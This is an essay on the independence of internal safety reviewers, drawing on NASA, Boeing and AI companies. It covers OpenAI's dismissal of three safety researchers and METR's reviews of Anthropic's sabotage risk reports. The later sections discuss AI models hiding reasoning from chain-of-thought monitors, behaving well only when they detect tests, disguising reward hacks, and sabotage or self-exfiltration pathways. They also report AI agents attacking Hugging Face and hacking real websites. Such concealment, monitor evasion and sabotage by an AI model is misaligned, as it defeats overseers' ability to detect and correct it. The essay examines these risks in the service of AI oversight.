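A reviewer can guard against this kind of drift by comparing today's decision with the original written standard, not just with the last decision. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards for any model that solves more than 20% of a set of hacking tasks. Its next model solves 22%, and the company decides that two points don't matter. After that, reviewers ask whether each new model is much more capable than the last one they approved. If each model scores three points more than the one before, five models later the score will be 37%. In every review after the first, the reviewers considered a rise of only three points, but the latest model is 17 points over the company's original limit.

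Comparing today's evidence with the original standard requires someone who will read that standard without relying on the decisions made since. A new employee or a colleague from another team could do this if the company gave them only those two things. An outsider could too, where the company has published its old policies. It would also help to record each exception as an exception, with the original limit and an expiry date, so that nobody mistakes it for a new rule.

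The original standard may have been wrong, and a company needs to be able to revise it as it learns. The reviewer has to ask what the company has learned that justifies the change. A better understanding of how the danger arises can justify it, but the lack of an accident last time is poor evidence, as the 24 safe shuttle flights were. In its new policy, Anthropic says it will try not to make its published safety goals less ambitious "simply because we are unable to achieve them". It applies this to its plans for future safety work, but a reviewer could also ask whether a capability threshold was relaxed for that reason.

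This check would have caught the O-ring problem in November 1981, when the second shuttle flight came back with an eroded ring and the standard still allowed no damage. It can't show why a standard changed or make anyone act on the result. When NASA formally barred launches in 1985, Mulloy imposed the bar and also had the power to waive it. He waived it for six flights in a row and then, by his own account, for Challenger's.

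## What makes an internal reviewer independent

A reviewer is independent to the degree that their pay, career, loyalties and information do not depend on the people under review. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the space shuttle's boosters, had a stake in its schedule, and someone with less at stake might have kept the bar on launches in place. No employee is completely independent, but some are much more so than others, and much of the difference comes from arrangements that a company can write down and an outsider can check.

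### Five arrangements to check

- Hiring, pay and promotion: a reviewer whose salary and next job depend on the head of a product has a reason to please that person. Someone who doesn't answer for the product, such as a committee of the board, could make those decisions instead.

- Reporting: a reviewer who reports only to the manager in charge of a launch has nowhere to go if that manager disagrees. It also matters whether the board gets the reviewer's own words. NASA's headquarters got one page in place of Thiokol's 18, and the page left out temperature.

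- Evidence: a reviewer who sees only a finished report can check its reasoning but not what its authors left out, such as the failed tasks that nobody inspected in the invented 100-task test.

- Power to block: some reviewers can stop a decision and others can only advise. A company can also choose something in between, and require anyone who overrules a reviewer to give written reasons or take the dispute to the board.

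- Dissent: a written objection lets later readers see what the decision-makers knew. It also identifies the objector, who then needs protection from retaliation.

A weakness in a reviewer's authority, access to information or incentives can cancel a strength in one of the others. A reviewer who can veto a launch but sees only a summary will seldom find a reason to block it. A reviewer whose bonus depends on the number of launches may have access to every test log and still not look for the ones that show problems. If the company blames her for accidents but never for delays, she will tend to use her veto too much.

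An employee could meet all five criteria and still own shares in the company and believe in what it is building. These arrangements reduce the pressure on reviewers but do much less to change their motives or existing beliefs.

### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large firms often organise their internal checks into "three lines of defence". The Institute of Internal Auditors, an international professional body, set out the model in a 2013 position paper and revised it in 2020. The first line is the managers who run the business and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists in risk and compliance, who advise and challenge those managers. The third is internal auditors, who check whether the other two lines are doing their jobs. Under the profession's standards, the head of internal audit answers to the board, which approves that person's appointment, pay and removal.

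Jonas Schuett, a researcher in AI governance, applied the model to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would form the first line, risk and compliance staff the second, and internal auditors the third. He argued that this structure could expose gaps in a company's risk coverage and help the board oversee management, but acknowledged that there was little evidence on how well the model works.

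In the 100-task example, the team that tested the model and reported 49.5% would be in the first line. A second-line reviewer would ask why nobody had inspected the 48 failed tasks. An internal auditor would check whether the second-line reviewer had been able to see the test records, whether anyone had overruled him, and whether the board knew, but she would not rescore the model.

Schuett argued for the third line in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, also from 2023. He said auditors could find risk practices that don't work, give the board a more accurate picture of the danger, and receive reports from whistleblowers. He also warned that an audit team slows work down, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether its members can recognise bad practices. Recognising them may be harder in AI than in banking, because the methods for testing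 models are new and change quickly.

In 2013 Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that the three lines of defence had given banks a misplaced sense of security. Banks had blurred who was responsible for what, and their risk, compliance and audit staff had lacked the status to challenge the front line. Reporting to the board does not ensure that senior researchers will take a safety reviewer seriously.

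### NASA's technical authority

In its 2003 report, the Columbia board found that NASA's safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for money and could not do detailed analyses of its own. It recommended an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's technical standards. Only this authority, and no longer project managers, would be able to waive them. The authority would also decide what counted as an anomaly and verify separately that each shuttle was ready to fly. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule.

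This is about as independent as an internal reviewer can get on the first four of the five points. NASA set up a version under its chief engineer, then reorganised it in 2006 so that engineers at its centres held the authority and could reach the chief engineer without going through project managers.

The arrangement faced a public test that June, at the readiness review for a flight of the shuttle Discovery. The chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, opposed the launch because foam could still break off one part of the fuel tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue, so the danger was mainly to the vehicle. The two objectors accepted this and did not appeal. Discovery launched in July and returned safely.

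The safe return is weak evidence that Griffin was right, just as 24 safe flights before Challenger were weak evidence that the shuttle was safe. But the objections reached Griffin with names and reasons attached, and he publicly took responsibility for the risk. On the eve of the Challenger launch, the engineers' objection had stopped with middle managers. Scolese and O'Connor, who had objected to Griffin's decision, also kept their careers. Scolese became NASA's associate administrator the following year, and O'Connor stayed in his post until 2011.

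NASA had therefore made dissent visible and reasonably safe, at least for senior officials, but the final decision stayed with an administrator who was also responsible for the schedule.

### Boeing's certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. Under a system that Boeing joined in 2009, the company selects and supervises these employees. It also pays them, although they are supposed to represent the FAA's interests.

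Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading had caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly. The US House transportation committee's 2020 report on its investigation, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, included the results of a survey that Boeing had run among its certifiers in November 2016, while the aircraft was in development. Of those who answered, 39% perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences if they reported it.

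The survey covered Boeing's certifiers in general, so it can't show that pressure decided any particular question about the 737 MAX. But the committee also described a simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result catastrophic. Some of Boeing's certifiers knew about the test, and the committee found no sign that they had told the FAA. In a 2019 report, an international team of aviation regulators also found signs of undue pressure on engineers who worked on the aircraft's certification.

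The House report does not establish whether a certifier who kept quiet about the simulator test was afraid or sincerely thought that an airline pilot would react faster. The FAA also has good reason to delegate, because Boeing's engineers know the aircraft better than FAA staff do, and the agency has too few people to check everything itself.

A law Congress passed in December 2020 requires the FAA to approve the certifiers a manufacturer selects and forbids managers to interfere with their work. An expert panel that reviewed Boeing for the FAA reported in 2024 that the company's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for interference. But the panel found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and layoff rankings.

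On paper, a Boeing certifier had more power than Scolese or O'Connor, because he could refuse to approve a design on the FAA's behalf. He also had access to technical evidence. But his pay was less independent and it was less safe for him to dissent. Nearly three in ten of his colleagues were afraid to report pressure. The comparison is imperfect because the two NASA officials were near the top of their organisation, while most certifiers were ordinary engineers. Still, it suggests that the power to block a design does little to protect a reviewer's independence if he is afraid to use it.

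### Review bodies at three AI companies

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's leadership (the chief executive or a designee) appoints the members and chair of its Safety Advisory Group. Members serve for one year, and the leadership may reappoint them. Rotation brings in people who have not grown used to earlier decisions, but it also allows the leadership to remove a member who objects too often by not reappointing her.

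The group receives a report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can ask for deeper research or an outside expert's opinion, but the framework does not allow it to "filibuster", and the leadership may act without it. The board can reverse the leadership's decisions.

OpenAI keeps a record of the group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can request a summary. Staff can raise concerns about how the company implements the framework as well as about breaches of it, a wider range of concerns than Anthropic's channel for non-compliance covers. According to OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, when the company accepts a risk, it records the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. A later reviewer could use that record to check for the kind of drift Vaughan described.

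These rules may soon change. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August it was rewriting the document, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, goes further than the published rules by proposing to require structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) run continues.

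It is also unclear what has happened to the staff who supply the group with evidence. The Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer decides together with the chief executive. In October 2024 the company gave that post to Jared Kaplan, its co-founder and chief science officer. He has the standing that the banks' risk staff lacked, but his wealth and reputation depend on the company. Anthropic also has an Alignment Stress-Testing team, whose job is to look for weaknesses in the company's safety work. The company published the team's review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, including the criticisms.

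Google DeepMind has two internal councils. As of 2025, its chief operating officer and a vice-president co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Shane Legg, a co-founder, led the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks. The *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 requires a corporate governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model that has reached one of the company's capability thresholds. It lists both councils and a Google-wide one as examples of bodies that review the company's plans for such models.

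| What to check | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring and pay | Leadership appoints the group; pay not public | Reviewers are employees; terms and pay not public | Executives lead the councils; other members' terms and pay not public |
| Reporting | To the leadership, with oversight by a board committee | To the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and trust see comments afterwards | Details not public |
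| Evidence | Staff reports and other relevant materials; can request more tests | Draft risk report; access to raw test records not public | Safety case; access to raw test records not public |
| Power to block | No, but the board can reverse decisions | No, but the board and trust must approve some decisions that rely on marginal risk | Yes, for general release of a model past a threshold |
| Dissent | Group's reasoning on record; treatment of minority views not public | Comments go to the decision-makers, the board and the trust; anonymous channel for breaches | Procedure not public |

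Google DeepMind's councils have the strongest formal power, but the people who lead them also run the company, so the councils are closer to decision-makers than to reviewers. Anthropic does best at recording dissent. None of the three companies has published how it pays or promotes its reviewers, so outsiders cannot check for the weakness that the expert panel still found at Boeing in 2024.

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, forbids large AI developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power to investigate. The act does not list private evaluators such as METR among these recipients, so an employee who takes the same concern to them has to rely mostly on what the company allows.

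### The dismissals at OpenAI

A public dispute over what OpenAI allows began in October 2026, after the company dismissed three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October. Wall Street Journal reporters reconstructed the events in *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, published by Hindustan Times.

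In July, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Korbak had been on the OpenAI team that worked with METR afterwards, and had complained internally that METR would not get enough access. Balesni was pressing for an agreement among AI companies to avoid designs that hide a model's written reasoning from the people monitoring it. Wang had signed a letter calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

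On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI began looking for the source. Its investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher who had helped METR analyse the Hugging Face attack, and they questioned several employees who knew him. They asked three of them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their chats with Greenblatt on the encrypted messaging app Signal to delete automatically. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed all three.

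OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on sensitive information. In a statement of 9 October that Financial Express reproduced, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". They said the company had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would keep forgiving mistakes made in good faith. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings. The company has also spoken of a "pattern of misconduct", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, but has not given details in public.

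The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni says he had permission to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he removed the company's secrets first.

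Wang, by contrast, says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and did not remove it when she asked, and she then opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what it objected to.

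Some evidence favours OpenAI's account. Shortly before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that he was allowed to say so. Mowshowitz, who is critical of OpenAI, quotes the post. If OpenAI punished Korbak for criticism alone, it had recently become less tolerant of criticism. Any AI company also has good reasons to protect its designs, and to worry when employees discuss work with outsiders in disappearing messages.

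On the other side, all three were unusually outspoken. Wang guessed that 8% to 10% of staff at the leading AI companies had signed the petition for slower development. If one employee in ten were that outspoken and OpenAI had picked three at random, the chance of all three being outspoken would be 1 in 1,000. But OpenAI was investigating contacts with a safety researcher, and people who have such contacts are likely to be worried about safety, so the coincidence is much weaker evidence of a motive than it looks.

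A better test would be how OpenAI treated other employees who had done the same things. Investigators questioned more people than the three who were dismissed, and nobody has made public what the others had done or what happened to them. It is also unknown what information OpenAI thinks the researchers mishandled, what the further breach of trust was, and who spoke to The Information. Greenblatt denies being the source. Some messages that could have supported either account no longer exist.

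The researchers are not sure why OpenAI dismissed them. Balesni wrote that he believed it was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. He later said that part of him wished it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

In a similar earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. Two disputed cases do not establish a pattern of retaliation, since companies that guard secrets also dismiss people who really have leaked them.

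### What has happened since

The researchers sent their letter to OpenAI's board and its safety committees, including the Safety Advisory Group. They asked the company to keep its promise to let outside evaluators work inside it, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations.

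The three had feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a reason to abandon outside assessment, but on 16 November it announced agreements with four outside assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. However, the agreements limit contact with staff. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, and that it can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

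There is also an approved list of employees. If someone who is not on it approaches Apollo's assessors, they have to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. For employees, this rule is at least clearer than the one Korbak had to guess at, but someone who is not on the list can't raise a serious worry with Apollo without the company finding out.

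On the day of the announcement, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (California Attorney General, 2026) accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies and putting growth ahead of safety. If the court upheld those claims, they would be evidence that internal checks had failed, but they would not show why OpenAI dismissed the researchers. OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. No court has yet tested the allegations (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026).

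### Why fear matters under either account

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in saying so, and no public survey of OpenAI's staff confirms it. But the fear would be reasonable even if OpenAI's account is entirely true. Employees know that three colleagues lost their jobs after dealing with outsiders, and they can't tell from the public explanation which act was unacceptable. A cautious employee will therefore avoid more than is forbidden, including some things the company wanted her to do.

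Fear can keep even a serious flaw from being reported when several people know about it. If five employees know of a flaw, and fear cuts each person's chance of reporting it from 30% to 10%, the chance that at least one of them reports it falls from 83% to 41%.

Fear also makes silence harder to interpret. Suppose 20% of assessments have such a flaw, and nobody reports flaws that don't exist. If each of the five reviewers has a 30% chance of speaking up about a flaw, hearing nothing lowers the probability of one from 20% to about 4%. If each has a 10% chance, hearing nothing lowers it only to about 13%. Even if nobody lies to her, an executive who assumes the chance is 30% when fear has reduced it to 10% will underestimate the risk by a factor of about three.

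A reviewer who finds that a model is more dangerous than the report claims has more to lose by saying so than one who finds a flaw that suits the company's plans. The reviewers with the most useful findings may therefore be the first to fall silent. Their fear can bias the evidence that decision-makers see towards releasing the model, even if none of the decision-makers wants to release it.

OpenAI may be unable to publish its reasons, because employees have a right to privacy and the details could reveal the secrets it wants to protect. Mowshowitz argues that assurances alone will not undo the damage, because the company would give the same ones whether or not it meant them. OpenAI could instead let someone outside the chain of command examine the evidence in confidence and tell staff whether it supported the dismissals. The Safety Advisory Group would be a poor choice, since the leadership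 appoints its members. A board committee would be better, and an outside investigator better still if the board chose the investigator and promised to publish the conclusion either way.

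## What reviews of AI companies' safety documents have found

In October 2025, Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, both reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would commit sabotage. This is the closest thing to a direct comparison of internal and external reviewers. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes the exercise as practice for a kind of assessment that Anthropic expected to need for more capable models.

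No release depended on the report's conclusion. Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May and had already decided that it was below the threshold that would make such a report compulsory. The authors therefore had less to gain from a reassuring conclusion than they would have had just before a launch, though finding that a model already in use was dangerous would still have been awkward.

### The argument under review

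Anthropic (2025) defined sabotage risk as the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes", and concluded that it was very low but not negligible. To reach this conclusion, it examined nine pathways by which the model could prepare the way for a disaster. The model might tamper with safety research, for example, or copy itself out of the company's computers. Three general claims weighed against most of these pathways:

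- Opus 4 is unreliable at complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of work on its own. Anthropic pointed to test results, to the similar limits of earlier models, and to basic mistakes such as errors in two-digit arithmetic.

- On complex tasks, Opus 4 can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model has to do an ordinary job while secretly completing a harmful side task. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning first, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. Anthropic conceded that better prompting might have improved its performance.

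- Opus 4 is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one conversation to the next. Anthropic relied mainly on an "alignment audit", which combined more than a dozen kinds of test with hundreds of hours of human interaction, and on monitoring how the model behaved when its own staff used it.

The claim about Opus 4's goals depends on the claim about concealment, because an audit that finds no dangerous goals is reassuring only if the model couldn't have hidden them from the auditors. Anthropic argued for the claim about concealment partly on the grounds that Opus 4 was bad at complex tasks in general. A mistake about concealment would therefore weaken a large part of the case.

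### A problem that METR's questions uncovered

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger wrote the internal review. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) says that the internal team had all the information the authors had, checked the facts and did its own analysis of many of the results. The internal team disagreed with some of the framing and METR disagreed on details, but both accepted the conclusion. According to Bowman and colleagues, both teams doubted some of the arguments and evidence.

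The agreement between the internal review and METR's is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent reviews would be. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR received a draft of the internal review soon after starting its own. Reading it could have led METR to repeat the insiders' objections, or to leave out points they had already covered. A problem that came to light only because of METR would be more informative.

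At least one finding concerned an Anthropic model's "chain of thought", the text in which it works through a problem before answering. Anthropic's monitors read this text for signs of bad behaviour. But if training penalises a model for writing about deception, the model may learn to leave deception out of this text and still deceive people.

METR sent Anthropic a checklist of ten assumptions and asked the company to confirm or explain each one. One was that the developer knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning might look misleadingly innocent. Anthropic first answered that training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The company then revised parts of its report.

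In the final version, Anthropic acknowledged that training had probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. It blamed "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions. It also said it had moved away from this kind of training in two newer models, and that working with METR had sped up some of the changes.

The internal reviewers worked for the company that had trained the model, so they had much easier access to the answer than METR did. METR had no better data, but it had a list of questions, similar to one it had used when evaluating OpenAI's GPT-5, and it asked for the details behind a reassuring answer. METR has since published the list, so an internal team could now ask the same questions. The episode is good evidence that insiders can overlook something their own colleagues could have told them, but weaker evidence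 that only an outsider could have found it.

The mistake made the model look easier to monitor than it was. It may have been an honest error, if the staff who answered METR didn't know what the staff who ran the training had done, just as NASA's headquarters didn't know about Thiokol's concern about cold weather. But it could also have come from one-sided scrutiny, if the staff accepted "negligible" because they liked the answer and would have double-checked "substantial". The published account fits both explanations. METR was unable to publish Anthropic's other answers, which might help to distinguish the two by showing whether staff had investigated unwelcome answers without prompting.

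Insiders also found problems before any reviewer did. Bowman says the first report took about six months, much of it spent asking people about who would notice if the model did something strange and how quickly they would respond. He mentions a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that turned out to matter for two or three of the pathways. Anthropic also declined to extend its reassuring conclusion to the two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, although that would have been convenient.

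### The direction of METR's objections

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the last version listed 3 and 9. A significant issue was one that created real uncertainty about a claim without changing the overall conclusion. At least 11 of the original 23 issues were gone from the last version, and probably more, because some of its 12 were new. Anthropic had rewritten parts of the report and answered other points directly. Someone who read only the final documents would therefore see a stronger report than the one METR first received.

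If motivated reasoning had affected the report, most of its errors should have made the model look safer. METR did not sort the issues it raised by whether they made the model look more or less safe, but readers can do so from its descriptions.

| What METR objected to | Significant issues | Minor issues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic was too confident of safety | 2 | 6 |
| Anthropic gave too little support for a reassuring claim | 1 | 1 |
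| The argument was unclear, with no obvious direction | 0 | 2 |
| Anthropic was too cautious | 0 | 0 |

One significant issue was concealment. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4 would have to plan a deception without writing down any of its reasoning, and that this was very unlikely. METR replied that hiding a bad goal might be simple enough not to need written reasoning, especially if training had discouraged the model from writing about such goals. METR called this "instinctual" misaligned reasoning, but still thought it unlikely in Opus 4.

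Another concerned "evaluation awareness", in which a model detects that it is being tested. Such a model could behave well only during tests. Anthropic had found clear written signs of this awareness in about 5% of the conversations in its automated audit, and had seen little change in the model's behaviour in those cases. But this count leaves out any conversation where the model detected the test and wrote nothing about it.

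The remaining significant issue was that Anthropic had not explained how it judged the difficulty of some kinds of sabotage, mainly targeted sabotage of safety research and poisoning of future models' training data. METR thought existing models might be able to do these if a company took no precautions. The difficulty therefore depended on Anthropic's precautions, and the company had not explained how they affected its judgement.

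One of the minor issues shows how evidence can look more reassuring than it is. "Reward hacking" is getting a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. After Anthropic trained Opus 4 against the hacks it caught, hacks in the model's code and mentions of hacking in its reasoning fell at the same rate. Anthropic argued that the mentions would have fallen faster if the model had been learning to hide its hacking.

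Suppose monitors at first catch 100 hacks, and the model mentions 80 of them in its reasoning. Later they catch 20, and the model mentions 16. The proportion is still 80%, so the model seems to be hacking less without becoming more secretive. But if it had also produced 50 hacks that were too well disguised to catch, and mentioned none of them, the monitors' figures would be the same. METR said it was not obvious what rates to expect from a model that was learning to hide its hacking, and thought Anthropic had overstated the evidence.

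Anthropic tested its auditors with exercises in which researchers deliberately trained a model to misbehave and the auditors tried to find the problem. The auditors succeeded, but METR said this was unsurprising because the misbehaviour was so broad and easy to trigger. METR could learn little from the result about whether the same auditors would notice rare or subtle misbehaviour.

### What the lean can show

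Ten of the 12 issues concern claims that made the model look safer than the evidence justified, and none concern claims that made it look less safe. Several of the ten are related, so they are not ten separate pieces of evidence of bias. The objections about concealment, evaluation awareness and reward hacking all depend on the possibility that training had taught the model to hide what it was doing.

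Reviewers of a safety argument also look for overconfidence. METR was assessing how well the evidence supported mostly reassuring claims, so it would usually find that the support was too weak. If Anthropic had underestimated the model's safety somewhere, correcting the mistake would only have strengthened its conclusion. If Anthropic's errors exaggerated and understated safety equally often, but METR was nine times as likely to list an error that exaggerated it as one that understated it, all ten listed errors would exaggerate safety about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

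The lean is therefore only weak evidence of motivated reasoning. Even if it comes from the report and not just from how METR read it, prior belief could explain it. Anthropic's staff had used earlier models for a long time without seeing serious sabotage. They relied openly on this experience, and could sincerely have expected Opus 4 to behave the same way.

METR also checked whether Anthropic had slanted the report by leaving out unwelcome evidence. It compared the public version with the full text and found that the omissions protected commercial secrets or guarded against misuse, as Anthropic had said. In the passages it compared, METR found no sign that Anthropic had used confidentiality as an excuse to hide bad results.

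### The Opus 4.6 report

METR was more critical of Anthropic's next sabotage risk report, on Claude Opus 4.6. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), its staff again read the unredacted text and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. However, it had two major disagreements with the company about evidence and reasoning, along with many minor ones.

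| METR's rating | Pilot report on Opus 4 (2025) | Report on Opus 4.6 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Overall conclusion | Agree | Agree |
| General claims | Agree with one, mostly agree with two | Agree with two, mostly agree with one, uncertain about one |
| Risk pathways | Agree on all nine | Agree on five, mostly agree on three |

METR accepted that Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 had found no evidence of dangerous goals, but it was uncertain about the claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the assessment. If the model could have hidden them, the finding is much weaker evidence that it had none.

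One of the two major disagreements was about this assessment. Many of the tests used artificial scenarios, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how often the model recognised them as tests or how that affected its behaviour. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more of the same kind. The other major disagreement was about how capable the model was, because Anthropic had given little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do without human help.

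In 2025, METR was less worried about concealment because Opus 4's abilities were so limited. Its doubts about capability made this reason harder to rely on in 2026, and it said it would have been less confident in its conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Public use is a reasonable test for common kinds of misbehaviour, since so many people would see them, but like the shuttle's 24 safe flights, it is a poor test for rare disasters. It also would not necessarily reveal sabotage inside Anthropic.

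Anthropic also argued that Opus 4.6 was similar enough to its predecessor, Opus 4.5, that it was very unlikely to have dangerous goals. METR replied that the changes in scale and training were too large for Opus 4.5's good behaviour to give strong assurance. It wanted experiments showing that similar changes had not affected behaviour in the past. Anthropic had made a similar argument in the pilot report, which compared Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 3.7. Even if each comparison is sound, a series of them could allow the kind of drift Vaughan described at NASA, because each new model only has to resemble the last one.

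One of METR's minor objections was that Anthropic had not said what kind or frequency of misbehaviour would count as evidence of dangerous goals. This is especially relevant to motivated reasoning because, without such a standard, the company could find each new example too mild or too rare, and nobody could show that it had changed its criteria.

Both reports set conditions for applying their conclusions to later models. Under the pilot report, for example, a new model that cut Opus 4's failure rate on any of the sabotage tests by more than half would put the conclusions in doubt. But a condition like this determines when Anthropic should look again, not what results would make the risk unacceptable.

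### Employees' opinions as evidence

Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of Opus 4.6's abilities was a small survey of its own employees. METR did not think such a survey would reliably catch dangerous abilities as they emerged. METR also found few predictions in Anthropic's report about which long tasks the model could complete, so later tests could prove little in it wrong.

A small survey of employees can miss a model's new ability because employees know only what they have seen the model do. Suppose one employee in 20 has given the model a task that reveals a dangerous ability. A survey of 15 randomly chosen employees would include nobody who had seen the ability about 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). With 60 employees, that would happen about 5% of the time. But if only three of the 60 reported something alarming, the company might decide that the other 57 were right.

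Surveying more employees would not correct for bias if they all hope for the same result. METR objected that the survey could miss abilities, not that employees had slanted their answers. Still, employees had a stake in the result and may have known which answer would be more convenient for the company. Anthropic could reduce this problem by asking staff for concrete examples of what the model had done, and only afterwards telling them how it would use their answers. Outsiders could then try to reproduce the examples.

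### An error that exaggerated the danger

The 2026 review includes a kind of error missing from METR's 2025 list. Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention, and called this concerning. It later told METR privately that its SHADE-Arena experiments had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported.

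Anthropic had published a result that made its model look more dangerous than it probably was, which is some evidence against a general bias towards judging its models safe. But the faulty result was also unwelcome, and people tend to find more faults in unwelcome results because they check them more carefully. Whether that happened here depends on why Anthropic re-examined the experiments and whether it examined its reassuring ones as closely. METR became slightly less worried about the model's ability to hide things, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in the report's other experiments.

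METR changed its mind in the company's favour on other points too. Anthropic had scanned its training environments for any that rewarded a model for seeking power. METR at first considered the information about this scan significantly inadequate. Anthropic then supplied more results and admitted that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the environments. Its staff had done a basic check of those and found nothing that seemed worse than the rest. METR downgraded the issue to a minor one. A reviewer looking only for reasons to condemn the report would have been less likely to do this.

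To keep objections from disappearing, METR published two reviews, one of the report as Anthropic first sent it on 11 February and one of a version revised by 3 March. METR (2026) recommends the first review to readers. The original report is more useful for detecting bias because it shows what Anthropic was prepared to claim before METR's formal review. The revised version should contain fewer mistakes, so it is more useful for judging the risk.

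### The August 2026 risk report

According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the company's August 2026 risk report but did not. Mowshowitz commented on the report as an outside reader, without the private answers that METR had received about the earlier reports. Like METR, he largely accepted the low estimate of present risk but rejected some of the arguments for it.

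Anthropic claimed that if a model were severely misaligned across many situations and nobody knew, something would still be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replied that a company is unlikely to have dealt with a problem it hasn't detected. He also doubted that ruling out eight listed pathways to disaster was enough. If a company designs its safeguards for eight particular threats, their success against those eight is weak evidence that they would stop threats it did not foresee.

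He was also sceptical of the argument that Anthropic's monitoring would reveal a badly misbehaving model. In one of the company's own evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to carry out a large review of past tests. Its staff found the problem in their own records once they had a reason to look, just as NASA's staff could have found the pattern in the O-ring damage.

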